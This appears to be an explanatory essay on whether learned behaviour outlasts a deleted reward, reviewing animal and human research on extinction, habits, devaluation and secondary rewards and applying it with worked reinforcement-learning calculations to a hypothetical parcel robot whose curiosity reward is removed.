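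Two other results from the same mice make it more puzzling that they stopped pressing so quickly. In one test, the laser fired every ten seconds as long as a mouse left the lever alone, and each press delayed the next pulse. Pressing was now counterproductive, yet it declined more slowly than when the laser was simply turned off. In another test, the laser stayed on for as long as a mouse held the lever down. If the stimulation had felt pleasant, the mice should have learned to hold the lever longer, but their presses became shorter. The pulses appear to have prompted the mice to press again without being something they wanted to prolong.

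Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) offer a similar explanation in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*. Their mice, which had the laser aimed at a neighbouring group of dopamine neurons, pressed more than 200 times in five minutes. After five minutes without the laser, they were down to fewer than 50. When the researchers then gave each mouse five free pulses, one per second, it went back to pressing at almost its original rate. Ilango and colleagues think that a burst of dopamine briefly makes an animal more likely to start an action it has learned, and that little lasting motivation remains afterwards.

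The mice's response to delays supports this. They pressed far less when they had to wait three or ten seconds between pulses. Other mice kept up about 150 presses in five minutes when every 15 presses earned a food pellet, but when 15 presses earned only a laser pulse, their pressing collapsed and fell further with more practice. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the mice were hungry when they worked for food and had no comparable need when they worked for the laser.

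Researchers had noticed decades earlier that animals stop working for electrical stimulation of the brain unusually fast once it is turned off. In 1962, C. I. Howarth and J. A. Deutsch argued that the stimulation creates a drive as well as satisfying it, and that the drive decays within seconds. They found that how long rats kept pressing depended on the time since the last pulse, not on the number of unrewarded presses. Other researchers attributed the effect to the procedure, because brain stimulation arrives the instant the lever moves, while a rat has to fetch and eat a pellet. When Gibson, Reid and colleagues gave rats sugar water directly at the lever in 1965, the two kinds of reward produced much more similar behaviour.

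If the drive has only decayed, the animal still has the learned link between lever and reward. The five free pulses are the best evidence of this. Because the pulses did not follow a press, they could not have raised the value of pressing under the temporal-difference rule, yet the mice began pressing again almost immediately. The mice must therefore have kept most of what they had learned while they sat idle.

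Most artificial agents have no such drive. A reward changes what the agent learns but has no direct effect on how eager it is at the next step. If the parcel robot works this way, its programmers should not expect the abrupt stop seen in the mice. An agent like *Never Give Up* might be an exception, because its network takes the latest bonus as an input. A string of zeros could change its behaviour before it had unlearned anything, and a single bonus could change it back.

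For another reason, the laser experiments are a poor guide to what happens when the robot's curiosity reward is deleted. The mice were working only for the laser, and there was nothing new to find. The robot also earns a task reward, and its curiosity may be tied to behaviour that this reward maintains.

### A bonus on top of food

Coimbra, Soares-Cunha and colleagues (2019), in *Role of laterodorsal tegmentum projections to nucleus accumbens in reward-related behaviors*, come closest to testing that case. They gave rats two levers that each earned a food pellet. One lever also switched on a laser for four seconds, which activated connections from a brainstem region to the nucleus accumbens. The laser worked like a bonus added to a task reward, and the researchers could remove either one.

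| What pressing the levers gave | What the 24 rats did |
|---|---|
| A pellet on both, plus the laser on one | Strongly preferred the laser lever |
| The laser on one, no pellets | Pressed both levers much less from the first session |
| A pellet on both, no laser | Still preferred the former laser lever on all four test days |

Twelve control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, developed no preference. In a separate test with the laser still working, the researchers swapped the levers, and the rats that did respond to the laser adjusted within a session, so their preference was not just a habit of going to one side of the chamber. In ten other rats, the laser silenced the same connections instead. These rats avoided the laser lever and continued to avoid it after the laser was off.

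Simple value learning can explain part of why the rats still preferred the old lever after the bonus was gone, without assuming that they still expected something from it. Suppose a pellet is worth 1, the laser adds 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. When the laser stops, the value of the old lever falls from 1.5 towards 1, and after 20 pellets it is 1.06. The other lever is worth exactly 1. A learner that always takes the better option would therefore stay with the old lever forever, because its value never falls below that of the other lever. The remaining preference doesn't reduce the rat's reward, so nothing corrects it.

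A learner that chooses more loosely would lose its preference faster. With the robot's earlier rule for random choice and a temperature of 0.2, it would take the old lever 92 per cent of the time at first and only 57 per cent after 20 pellets. The rats' preference did not weaken in this way over four days, and they pressed the old lever slightly more. Coimbra and colleagues suggest that the laser had changed how much the pellet from that lever was worth to the rats. They also point out that the rats had recently gone through a stretch without pellets, so the return of food may have sent them back to the lever they preferred and made them press it more vigorously.

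Whether the preference lasts probably depends on the exact connections involved. In mice, the researchers could stimulate one type of neuron at a time. Eight mice whose acetylcholine-releasing neurons were stimulated still preferred the lever previously paired with the laser after the laser stopped. In 11 mice whose glutamate-releasing neurons were stimulated, the preference weakened over the test sessions.

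For the parcel robot, the two levers correspond to a new corridor and a familiar one that lead to the same desk equally fast. If the curiosity reward once made the new corridor more attractive, the robot could keep taking new corridors indefinitely after the reward is deleted, without slowing its deliveries. If new corridors are slightly slower, further learning should end the preference. Suppose a route through a new corridor is worth 0.98 and the familiar route 1. A robot that always takes the route it estimates to be better, with the same leftover bonus of 0.5 and the same learning rate, would switch to the familiar route after 31 deliveries.

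This is the closest match in the animal evidence, because the experimenters removed an added reward but kept the task reward, the levers and the sounds that accompanied each pellet the same. The match is imperfect because the laser had nothing to do with novelty and could not by itself keep the rats pressing when the pellets stopped. A curiosity reward, by contrast, is meant to keep an agent exploring when it earns nothing else.

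### Blocking the reward with a drug

A drug that blocks dopamine receptors can, in principle, remove the reward from an outcome without removing the outcome. In 1978, Roy Wise and colleagues gave the dopamine blocker pimozide to hungry rats that had learned to press a lever for food. The lever still delivered food, and the rats pressed more or less normally at first, but then they slowed down and stopped, much like undrugged rats whose presses no longer produced food. Wise and colleagues concluded that pimozide had taken the pleasure out of food.

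The rats pressed normally at first and then gradually less, as one would expect of a robot whose curiosity reward has been deleted. The normal start also shows that the drug had not simply made them unable to press.

But dopamine also affects how much effort an animal will make, so the rats may have slowed down for that reason instead. John Salamone and others let rats choose between pressing a lever for food they liked and eating freely available ordinary chow. After a low dose of a dopamine blocker, the rats pressed less and ate more chow. They still wanted food but would no longer work as hard for it. Kent Berridge and colleagues also found that rats on pimozide still show the facial reactions that go with a pleasant taste, which is evidence against the idea that food has lost its pleasure.

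Both readings may be partly right, since dopamine could carry the error signal for learning and also affect effort. If so, the drug would make the pressing decline faster or further than removing the reward alone would. Deleting the reward term from an artificial agent's program, by contrast, does not change its willingness to act. The pimozide study is therefore better evidence that behaviour outlasts the reward at first than of how long the behaviour takes to fade.

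### People who stop taking a dopamine drug

Parkinson's disease destroys many of the brain's dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In a survey of 3,090 patients that Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, 17 per cent of those taking an agonist had at least one such problem, compared with 7 per cent of those who were not.

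If the drug makes these activities more rewarding, stopping it resembles removing a bonus. The casino still pays out as often as before, but the drug no longer adds to the reward. In 2008, Mamikonyan and colleagues reported on 15 patients they had re-interviewed an average of 29 months after the first assessment. Twelve had stopped their agonist or cut the dose substantially, usually taking more levodopa, another Parkinson's drug, instead. All 12 said that their symptoms had gone or eased, and 10 no longer met the criteria for a disorder.

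One interview after more than two years cannot show how quickly they recovered. In a French study published in 2018, Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients with yearly visits and found that the problems resolved progressively after patients stopped the drug. This suggests gradual recovery, although yearly visits would miss a change that took a few weeks. Some patients also find it hard to stop. Rabinak and Nirenberg reported in 2010 that 5 of 26 patients who reduced their agonist developed withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety and craving. All five had already had an impulse-control problem.

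The evidence gives some support to the idea that behaviour learned under an artificial reward will fade, but the comparison is loose. The agonist may drive the behaviour directly while it is in the body, in which case stopping it removes a cause and patients have nothing to unlearn. Gambling and shopping are also still rewarding without the drug, so recovery means a return to a normal level, not to zero. Two of the 12 patients still had a disorder, but the group is too small to show how often the behaviour persists.

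### Animals rewarded for doing something different

Novelty can also lie in the animal's own behaviour. In a 1985 study, Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer had pigeons peck eight times across two keys and gave them food only if the sequence of left and right pecks differed from each of their most recent ones. In the hardest condition, it had to differ from the last 50. Eight pecks allow 256 sequences, so a bird pecking at random would succeed about 82 per cent of the time in that condition. The pigeons learned to vary their sequences a great deal. They became far more repetitive when they received food just as often but regardless of what they did, so their variety depended on being rewarded for it.

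This resembles a bonus based on how recently the agent did something, and in that respect it models a curiosity reward better than a single flashing light does. However, when the reward stops, the food is missing.

Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs published the most relevant test in 2001. They gave some rats food for varying short sequences of responses and others for repeating one sequence, then stopped the food. All the rats responded less often, and their sequences became more varied, including those of rats that had been rewarded for repeating. But the rats largely kept the pattern they had learned, in that each rat's most common sequences stayed the most common, though its rare ones became somewhat less rare. The researchers describe this as mostly doing what had worked before and occasionally trying something very different.

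The rats put less effort into the task long before they stopped doing it the way they had learned. A robot that behaved similarly would open fewer doors after its curiosity reward was deleted, but it would still choose unfamiliar ones when it went out. Counting the doors it opens each day would then exaggerate how much its preference had changed. The share of those doors that are new would be a better measure.

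## Habits: actions that no longer depend on what they bring

The rats that kept their learned sequences after the food stopped may have been acting partly from habit, in the narrower sense psychologists give the word. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* calls an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. A habit needs neither, because a familiar situation triggers it. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of someone who enters a dark room and reaches for the light switch even though it is broken.

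A parcel robot that opens doors out of habit might keep opening them after it no longer places any value on new rooms.

### The devaluation test

Watching a rat press a lever doesn't show whether it presses for the food or out of habit. To find out, researchers first train the rat to press for pellets. They then make the pellets repulsive while the rat has no access to the lever, usually by letting it eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Control rats get the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so they don't connect the two. Finally, the researchers give every rat the lever back, but pressing no longer produces pellets.

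A goal-directed rat should press less than the controls from the start, because it can combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. A rat with a habit should press as much as the controls, even though it would refuse a pellet. The researchers leave out the food so that the rats can't learn on the spot to stop, as the amphetamine-treated rats described earlier did. All the rats slow down eventually, so the relevant result is the difference between the groups.

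In 1982, Adams used this test to find out whether practice turns an action into a habit. As Nelson describes the experiment, some rats earned 100 rewards and others 500, one per press. After the lithium chloride treatment, the rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed significantly less than their controls, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as theirs. When pressing brought the reward again, the treated rats in both groups pressed less than their controls. The rats with long training had therefore learned to dislike the reward, but this had little effect on their pressing until the reward returned.

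Adams also showed that the number of presses did not fully explain whether a habit formed. He had other rats press about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Rats that did this in two days still responded to the devaluation, while rats that spread it over ten days did not. In another experiment, rats that earned 500 rewards formed a habit and rats that earned 100 did not. A third group earned 100 rewards by pressing and received another 400 for free, in sessions without a lever, and these rats also formed a habit. Long exposure to the reward evidently mattered, and so did spacing. An agent that received a curiosity reward over several years would have had plenty of both.

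Whether a habit forms also depends on how the animal earns its reward. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared rats that got food after a certain number of lever presses with rats that got it for the first press after a certain time. After the same modest amount of training, only the rats on the timed schedule had formed a habit. A curiosity reward can work either way. A robot in a building full of new rooms earns more by opening more doors, whereas a robot that checks a notice board has to wait for new notices to appear. If robots learned as rats do, checking the board would become a habit sooner than exploring the building.

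But practice doesn't always produce a habit. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions and two rewards, and found that even the heavily practised action stayed sensitive to devaluation. Dickinson and colleagues suggested that such variety keeps the link between action and reward noticeable. The parcel robot also has many possible actions and two kinds of reward, so it resembles these rats more than Adams's.

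### Stored values or mere repetition

Researchers have proposed two quite different mechanisms for habits, and these make opposite predictions about what happens when a reward ends.

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that habits come from model-free learning. In their account, an animal has both a model-based and a model-free system, and the more reliable one controls its behavior. After long practice, that is often the model-free system. This explains why a well-trained rat keeps pressing the lever in the devaluation test. It has not yet pressed the lever and received a repulsive pellet, so nothing has lowered its stored value for pressing.

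On this account, a habit is a learned value that hasn't yet been updated to reflect a change in reward. After the designer deletes the parcel robot's curiosity reward, such a habit would fade one door at a time, as temporal-difference learning already predicts.

In 2019, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed that habits form through repetition alone, without any stored value. For each situation and action, the agent keeps a habit strength H and updates it by

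H ← H + α(a − H),

where a is 1 if the agent took the action and 0 if it did something else. The reward doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only indirectly, because a goal-directed system has to make the agent choose the action often enough for the habit to grow.

Suppose the robot's habit strength for opening unfamiliar doors is 0.9 when the curiosity reward ends, and α is 0.1. After ten unrewarded doors, its learned value for them has fallen from 1 to 0.35, but the habit strength has risen to 0.97. In a simplified version of the theory, the robot adds habit strength and value for each option and chooses the option with the larger total. Once the doors' learned value has gone, opening one scores nearly 1, while walking on to the depot, which is worth 0.2, scores little more than 0.2. The robot therefore keeps opening doors indefinitely, and each one strengthens the habit. Only an alternative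 worth more than 1 would reliably stop it. If something else made the robot walk past the next ten doors, its habit strength would fall to 0.34.

Miller and colleagues' full model is less extreme because it includes a mechanism that adjusts the habit's influence. The two accounts still imply different remedies. If habits are stored values, the robot can unlearn its habit by opening unrewarding doors, but if they come from repetition, it has to do something else when it meets a door.

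### A dopamine signal for what the animal does

To learn from repetition, the brain must register an *action prediction error*, the gap between what the animal does and how strongly the situation predicted that action (a − H in the formula above). *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal of this sort in mice.

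The mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and had to choose a left or right port to get a reward. In the ventral striatum, at the base of the brain's main movement and learning centre, dopamine rose after rewards and dipped when none came. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This rise shrank as the mice practised, and was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made after the same sound. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it.

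The researchers then replaced one familiar sound with white noise, and the signal grew again. That fits an action prediction error, since the unfamiliar sound did not predict the familiar movement. It doesn't fit a simple response to novelty, because the same noise produced no significant signal when the mice explored an open arena.

They also tested whether the signal drives learning. When they triggered dopamine release in the tail as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely to make that choice later in the session, but the release did not bias the current choice. The mice also neither sought out nor avoided places where they received it. The dopamine apparently strengthened the link between sound and movement without being pleasant.

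Repetition alone could not have taught the mice the task. In a computer simulation, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random, because it was repeating its own random choices. A learner that also had reward prediction errors mastered the task, and did so faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. In the mice, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, but the effect grew consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time. This suggests that a curiosity reward might be necessary to establish a routine but not to keep it going.

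Greenstreet and colleagues did not stop the reward, however, so they did not observe a habit outlasting it. They cite evidence that learned responses stored in the equivalent region in primates last more than 100 days without reinforcement. This shows how durable the memory is, but not how often an animal would act on it when it had a better option. Repetition is also a poor explanation for some of Adams's findings. Among rats that pressed the same number of times, whether a habit formed depended on how many days the training took, and free rewards encouraged a habit without increasing how much the rats pressed.

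The idea that habits are stored values is also hard to reconcile with evidence from people. In several studies, volunteers who relied more on model-based choice in a separate task adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, as expected. But how well they adjusted was unrelated to how much they relied on model-free learning, and the two should be related if habits are stored model-free values.

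### People who would not form habits

Until 2018, only one experiment had shown that extra practice makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same effect five times, twice by repeating Tricomi's experiment as closely as they could.

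| What people learned to do | Number of people | Amounts of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

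None of the experiments showed that more practice made people less flexible. In the shock experiment, for example, after the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other. People in the snack experiments kept pressing to some extent for the snack they had tired of, but no more so after thousands of extra presses.

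Two other teams then repeated the snack experiment, one of them inside a brain scanner, as Tricomi had done. Neither found any effect of practice. But most people in both practice groups hadn't changed their behaviour after eating their fill, so both teams concluded that a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps for later. They replaced the food with pictures of gold bars and diamonds worth real money, then told people that one of the pictures would now cost them money. Among 107 people, practice again made no difference, and most people now adjusted their behaviour. Those who kept pressing for the costly picture tended to be the ones who hadn't understood the change. When the researchers reanalysed the two earlier teams' data, they found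 that the devaluation had also worked less well for the people who kept pressing.

Changing the test doesn't seem to help detect habits either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* weakened the link between pressing and reward without changing the reward, and again found no habit. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people feel they were responding more automatically but did not make their responses more habitual.

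These failures may be due to short training. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) therefore moved the experiment to people's own phones. For three or ten days, 133 volunteers could open an app whenever they liked to dig for gold, which was worth real money. Opening the app cost a little, and they found gold about once in three tries. One day the app showed a message that their warehouse was full, so any more gold would be worthless until the next morning.

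According to the study's statistical model, people who had used the app for three days then opened it about 88 per cent less than on the day before. The estimated drop was about 77 and 72 per cent in the two groups that had used it for ten days. The smaller drop after longer use is some evidence of habit, and opening the app involves checking for something, which is closer to curiosity than pressing a key for crisps. But habit accounted for only a small part of the behaviour, and the flexibility scores that the researchers calculated for each person did not differ between short and long training.

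Time pressure may also bring habits out. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, and flexibly when they had longer to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a task that brings out inflexible responses within about an hour, although the researchers excluded roughly half the participants in one version and 30 per cent in another. People seem to form habits in the laboratory but override them when they have time to think. An agent that plans could presumably do the same, but only if its planner no longer valued new rooms, since otherwise it would have no reason to override the habit.

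### Why new places tend to break habits

Habits in animals are also less permanent than they look. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats with an established habit became goal-directed again. In one experiment, Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a little lever training in one chamber and much more in another, then made them averse to the food pellets in both chambers. The rats pressed as much as controls in the chamber with the long training, as expected of a habit, but less than controls in the other. Another experiment added a third chamber, where the rats had never pressed the lever, and their pressing appeared goal-directed there too.

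Surprises can have the same effect. When rats that had always worked for grain pellets got sugar pellets for a single session, or the reverse, their pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. In another experiment, feeding the rats an unexpected kind of pellet in their home cage just before the test was enough. Bouton concludes that a habit suppresses the older, goal-directed knowledge in a particular setting without erasing it, much as extinction does to a response. He thinks this makes sense because an animal in a new situation needs to learn which goals are available.

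Predictable rewards also seem to help habits form. Thrailkill and colleagues trained rats to press a lever whenever a tone sounded. The rats formed a habit if every tone offered a reward. If only half the tones did, they stayed goal-directed, even after 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewards. In the same laboratory, about 360 rewards can be enough to form a habit under simpler conditions. In a later version, both groups had the same number of rewarded tones, so the rats with the unreliable tone heard twice as many tones. They still did not form a habit, which is more evidence that repetition alone isn't enough. Bouton suggests that an animal stops paying attention to what it is doing once the result is certain. However, when the signal was the lever sliding into the chamber, rats formed a habit with either predictable or unpredictable rewards.

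Novelty-seeking is therefore unlikely to be a habit, because it takes the agent to new places, produces surprises, and is rewarded irregularly. The partial-reinforcement effect could make it slow to fade even if it remained goal-directed throughout.

### What could become automatic

A habit also needs a familiar trigger. The robot can't have a habit of entering room 412 if it has never seen that room. In Greenstreet and colleagues' experiment, mice that responded expertly to familiar tones chose less accurately when white noise replaced the tones, so the habit did not simply carry over to the new sound.

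Only general routines, such as approaching an object, turning a handle or sending a query to a search engine, could become habits, because their triggers can be familiar even when the results are new. The robot has seen thousands of closed doors, so the sight of one could make it turn the handle even if it doesn't expect to find a new room.

A routine like this would be easy to mistake for curiosity. If closed doors in general trigger it, the robot should also open doors to rooms it knows well, whereas a robot that still values novelty should skip them. However, the curiosity reward would have taught the robot to distinguish between these doors, because it rewarded opening only the unfamiliar ones. The routine could therefore depend on an internal signal of unfamiliarity, which many artificial agents probably develop. Such a robot would approach whatever was new without valuing novelty. In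 animals, a change of surroundings tends to restore goal-directed control, which seems to give them some protection against this. A neural network that maps situations directly to actions has no such mechanism unless somebody builds one.

The evidence on such routines is limited and mixed. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice with long training kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but they still adjusted how often they licked and checked the food tray. Their checking thus remained goal-directed even though their pressing had become a habit. The people with the gold app, however, did show a slight habit of checking.

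A designer could run a version of the devaluation test on the robot. After deleting the curiosity reward, they would carry the robot into several new rooms, so that it learned that novelty no longer brings reward but never opened a door itself. They would then turn off all learning and put the robot in front of an unfamiliar door. If it had opened doors for what was behind them, and could plan, it should leave this one shut. If it opened the door anyway, the routine would no longer depend on its outcome. The robot has to be carried because, if it opened the doors itself, it could learn directly that opening them was useless.

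### Local changes and artificial agents

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a similar test of whether agents with a model of the world use it properly. Van Seijen and colleagues introduced it in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), where LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". The agent first learns a task with two possible destinations, one of which gives more reward. The researchers then lower the reward there, so that the other destination becomes the best choice, and for a while they let the agent move only in the area around the changed destination. The agent learns that the reward has dropped but gets no new experience anywhere else. Afterwards, the researchers start it from all over the environment and measure the LoCA regret, which is how much reward it loses before it behaves optimally. An ideal model-based agent would have no regret, because it could work out from anywhere that the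 other destination was now better.

MuZero, which plans with a learned model, did much better on Mountain Car than Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, but still fell well short of the ideal. In this simple task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The shortfall surprised the researchers because MuZero was among the best agents at learning Atari games from limited experience. They suggest that the same design choices may explain both findings. Some models partly predict what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it has so far. This helps the agent learn a single task quickly, but it also builds the agent's old behaviour into the model's predictions, which are then slow to change.

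In 2022, Wan and colleagues simplified the test and found that two other deep model-based agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly. One difficulty is that the replay memory holds outdated rewards, just as it can hold old exploration bonuses, but emptying it makes the agent's model of the rest of the world worse. In 2023, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues had agents delete only the old memories that resembled what they had just experienced, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 then adapted well.

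These tests change the reward at one destination, whereas deleting a curiosity reward makes every new place unrewarding. But the robot faces the same problem, because it learns in the new rooms that they no longer give a reward and has to apply this at the depot, several corridors away. A planner that did this perfectly would stop making trips to new rooms as soon as it learned that they were unrewarding. One that adapted like MuZero would keep setting out for them for a time, although the rooms themselves no longer attracted it. An observer could easily mistake these trips for a habit, but they would stop once the agent's predictions reflected the change.

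## Secondary rewards and motives that outlive their source

A habit can persist after the agent has stopped valuing the result. Novelty might also keep some value for the agent after a designer removes the curiosity reward, because other rewards followed novelty during training. A *secondary reward* is an event that has become rewarding because a primary reward followed it. Money is the usual example, since people want it mainly for what it has brought them.

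### How a light comes to be worth working for

Suppose a light always comes on just before an animal gets food worth 1. The update rule gives the light a value close to 1. If the animal then does something that turns on the light, and γ is 0.9, the prediction error is about 0.9 although no food has arrived. This error strengthens the action much as food would.

An animal that presses a lever for both light and food may be working only for the food. Researchers therefore test whether it will learn a new response for the light alone. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Rats first see a light followed by food, with no lever in the chamber. Researchers then add a lever that turns on the light but never produces food, and the rats press it repeatedly.

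Rats that press for a light paired with food could still be hoping that the light will bring food. In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues tested this by teaching rats that a light preceded a sugar solution, then making them averse to the solution. The rats still pressed for the light. Rigoli concludes that they valued the light for itself and not as a means to the sugar. They would also have kept pressing if the light had a stored value that nothing had yet lowered, much as in a model-free habit. The experiment shows that a secondary reward can survive the devaluation of its source, but not for how long.

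Robertson and Jutkiewicz (2020), in *Effects of dose on acquisition and persistence of a new response*, measured how long a cue paired with a drug stays rewarding. They gave 48 rats 20 infusions a day of remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, for five days. For half the rats, each infusion came with a cue of light and white noise. The other half received the same number of infusions and cues, but at unrelated times. The researchers then stopped the infusions and added two holes to the chamber. Poking one hole turned on the light and noise about half the time, and poking the other did nothing.

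Over 28 daily one-hour sessions, the rats that had received the drug and signal together poked the working hole 321 times on average, compared with 222 for the other rats. Both groups poked the dummy hole about 100 times. The pairing made little difference at the lowest of three doses. Its effect was medium or large for up to 20 days at the middle dose and up to 28 days at the highest. By the end, the groups poked about equally. Each group had only eight rats at each dose, and the difference was not statistically significant on any single day.

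After 100 signals with the drug, the paired rats therefore had about 160 without it before the effect disappeared. The parcel robot, with its learning rate of 0.1, would lose most of a learned value after 20 signals without reward. The other rats may have poked the working hole because light and noise are mildly rewarding in themselves, as in the experiments on sensory reinforcement, or because some of their infusions coincided with a signal by chance.

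Robertson and Jutkiewicz contrast their result with earlier work by Di Ciano and Everitt, in which rats kept responding for a drug-paired cue for up to 59 days. Those rats were tested only occasionally. If a cue loses value each time it appears without the drug, its value should last longer with fewer tests, though the earlier study also used different drugs.

A secondary reward can pass its value on to another stimulus. Rigoli describes an experiment by Rescorla in which a light preceded food, and later a tone preceded the light with no food given. After the researchers devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Apparently they had responded to the light because it made them think of the food, while the tone had gained a value of its own. Nobody has tested whether animals in this situation would work to hear the tone.

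However, a cue doesn't become rewarding just because an animal can infer that it leads to a reward. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats pressed a lever for a cue that had directly preceded a reward, but not for a cue they could connect with the reward only through another cue. By analogy, for new rooms to become rewarding, they would have to come before something the robot already found rewarding. It would not be enough for the robot to infer later that they could lead to it.

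### What a surviving reward adds

Suppose one unfamiliar room in twenty contains a mislaid parcel, and returning it earns the parcel robot a task reward of 10. During training, the robot also got a curiosity reward of 1 for entering each unfamiliar room. Entering one was therefore worth 1.5 on average, and removing the curiosity reward still leaves 0.5.

The value V stops falling when the prediction errors average out to zero. If a reward r follows novelty with probability p, this happens when

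p(r − V) + (1 − p)(0 − V) = 0, which gives V = p·r.

With p at 0.05 and r at 10, the value averages 0.62 after 20 doors and eventually settles at 0.5. If the reward comes three steps after the door and γ is 0.9, the value settles at 0.9³ × 0.5, or 0.36. Both settled values are above the depot's 0.2, so on average the robot will still prefer unfamiliar doors.

But the value swings widely around its average. If the robot makes a find when the value is 0.5, the value rises to 1.45, and 19 empty rooms in a row then bring it below 0.2. Such a run has about a 38 per cent chance of happening. A greedy robot then goes back to the depot and may never learn that the doors were worth more. Whether the robot keeps a useful preference can therefore depend partly on luck, though a smaller learning rate makes such a drop much less likely.

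The reward also has to follow novelty more often than the alternative. If mislaid parcels turned up just as often in familiar rooms, those rooms would be worth 0.5 too, and the robot would have no reason to prefer new ones. Robertson and Jutkiewicz's control rats received the drug just as often, but they could predict little from the signal about when the drug would come.

Novelty keeps its value in this way because it still sometimes leads to reward. If the staff stopped mislaying parcels, p would drop to zero and the value would fade, like that of any other secondary reward. Until then, the robot might look as if it liked novelty for its own sake, because its value function stores 0.5 without recording why. It may also open unfamiliar doors in a building where nobody has ever lost a parcel, until it has found enough empty rooms to lower that value.

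### Rewards that support only each other

Two secondary rewards can seem to keep each other going. Suppose that finding a new room lets the robot update its map, and the updated map leads it to another new room. Each event precedes the other, so each gains value from it. Without a primary reward anywhere in the loop, the values must satisfy

V(room) = γ·V(map) and V(map) = γ·V(room),

so V(room) = γ²·V(room). When γ is below 1, this is true only if both values are zero.

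Both values can take a long time to reach zero. Suppose they start at 1 and the robot updates them together once per round, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each then loses a tenth of the gap between V and γV per round, which is 1 per cent of its value when γ is 0.9. The table compares this with the other cases at the same learning rate.

| What follows a new room after the deletion | Value after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 500 rounds |
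|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Only another secondary reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Only another secondary reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| A surviving reward averaging 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Someone who watched the robot for a hundred rounds could easily mistake a slowly failing loop for a permanent motive. With γ at 0.99, the loop looks stronger after a hundred rounds than the value that a real reward supports.

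A small surviving reward can also have more influence when the robot earns it repeatedly in a loop. If each round ends with a reward averaging 0.05 and γ is 0.9, the value of the step that earns it settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.26, because the robot also counts the rewards of later rounds. The reward can therefore sustain a whole cycle of exploring and mapping, even though earning it once could not compete with a depot worth 0.2.

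### What else could pay for novelty

In Byrnes's design, the reward function is a set of built-in drives, which programmers might write as a sum of terms. Deleting the curiosity term leaves the code for the others unchanged. Any of them can still sustain novelty-seeking if its reward follows novelty often enough.

Task success is the most obvious secondary reward, since exploration sometimes turns up a shortcut or a useful tool. A planner may also seek information deliberately for this reason, but the stored value p·r doesn't require planning.

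*Approval* could matter even more in an agent that people raise and teach. Byrnes suggests giving a young AGI a drive to attend to people, who often respond warmly to a good question or an unexpected discovery. Rigoli reviews evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek closeness, shared attention and cooperation with adults, so human children probably find approval rewarding too. If the owner praises the robot for one discovery in ten and praise is worth 3, approval alone keeps the average reward for a new room at 0.3.

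*Relief from confusion* is harder to judge. New things are often confusing, and working them out may feel good. In a 2012 brain-scanning study by Marieke Jepma and colleagues, blurred pictures activated regions associated with conflict and arousal, and seeing the clear versions activated regions associated with reward. But if confusion is unpleasant, an agent may gain nothing by seeking it. If entering a confusing room gives a reward of −0.4 and understanding it one step later gives 0.4, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the visit is worth −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4, or −0.04. Relief supports novelty-seeking only if its discounted value exceeds the penalty for confusion. Programmers might also have combined the rewards for relief and novelty in one curiosity term, in which case deleting it would remove both.

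The programmers could not delete these other rewards, because the robot needs the task reward to do its job, and approval may be what makes it listen to people. They could record how often each remaining reward follows a visit to a new room and multiply that frequency by the reward's size. This would give them a rough estimate of how much novelty-seeking to expect after the learned value has settled.

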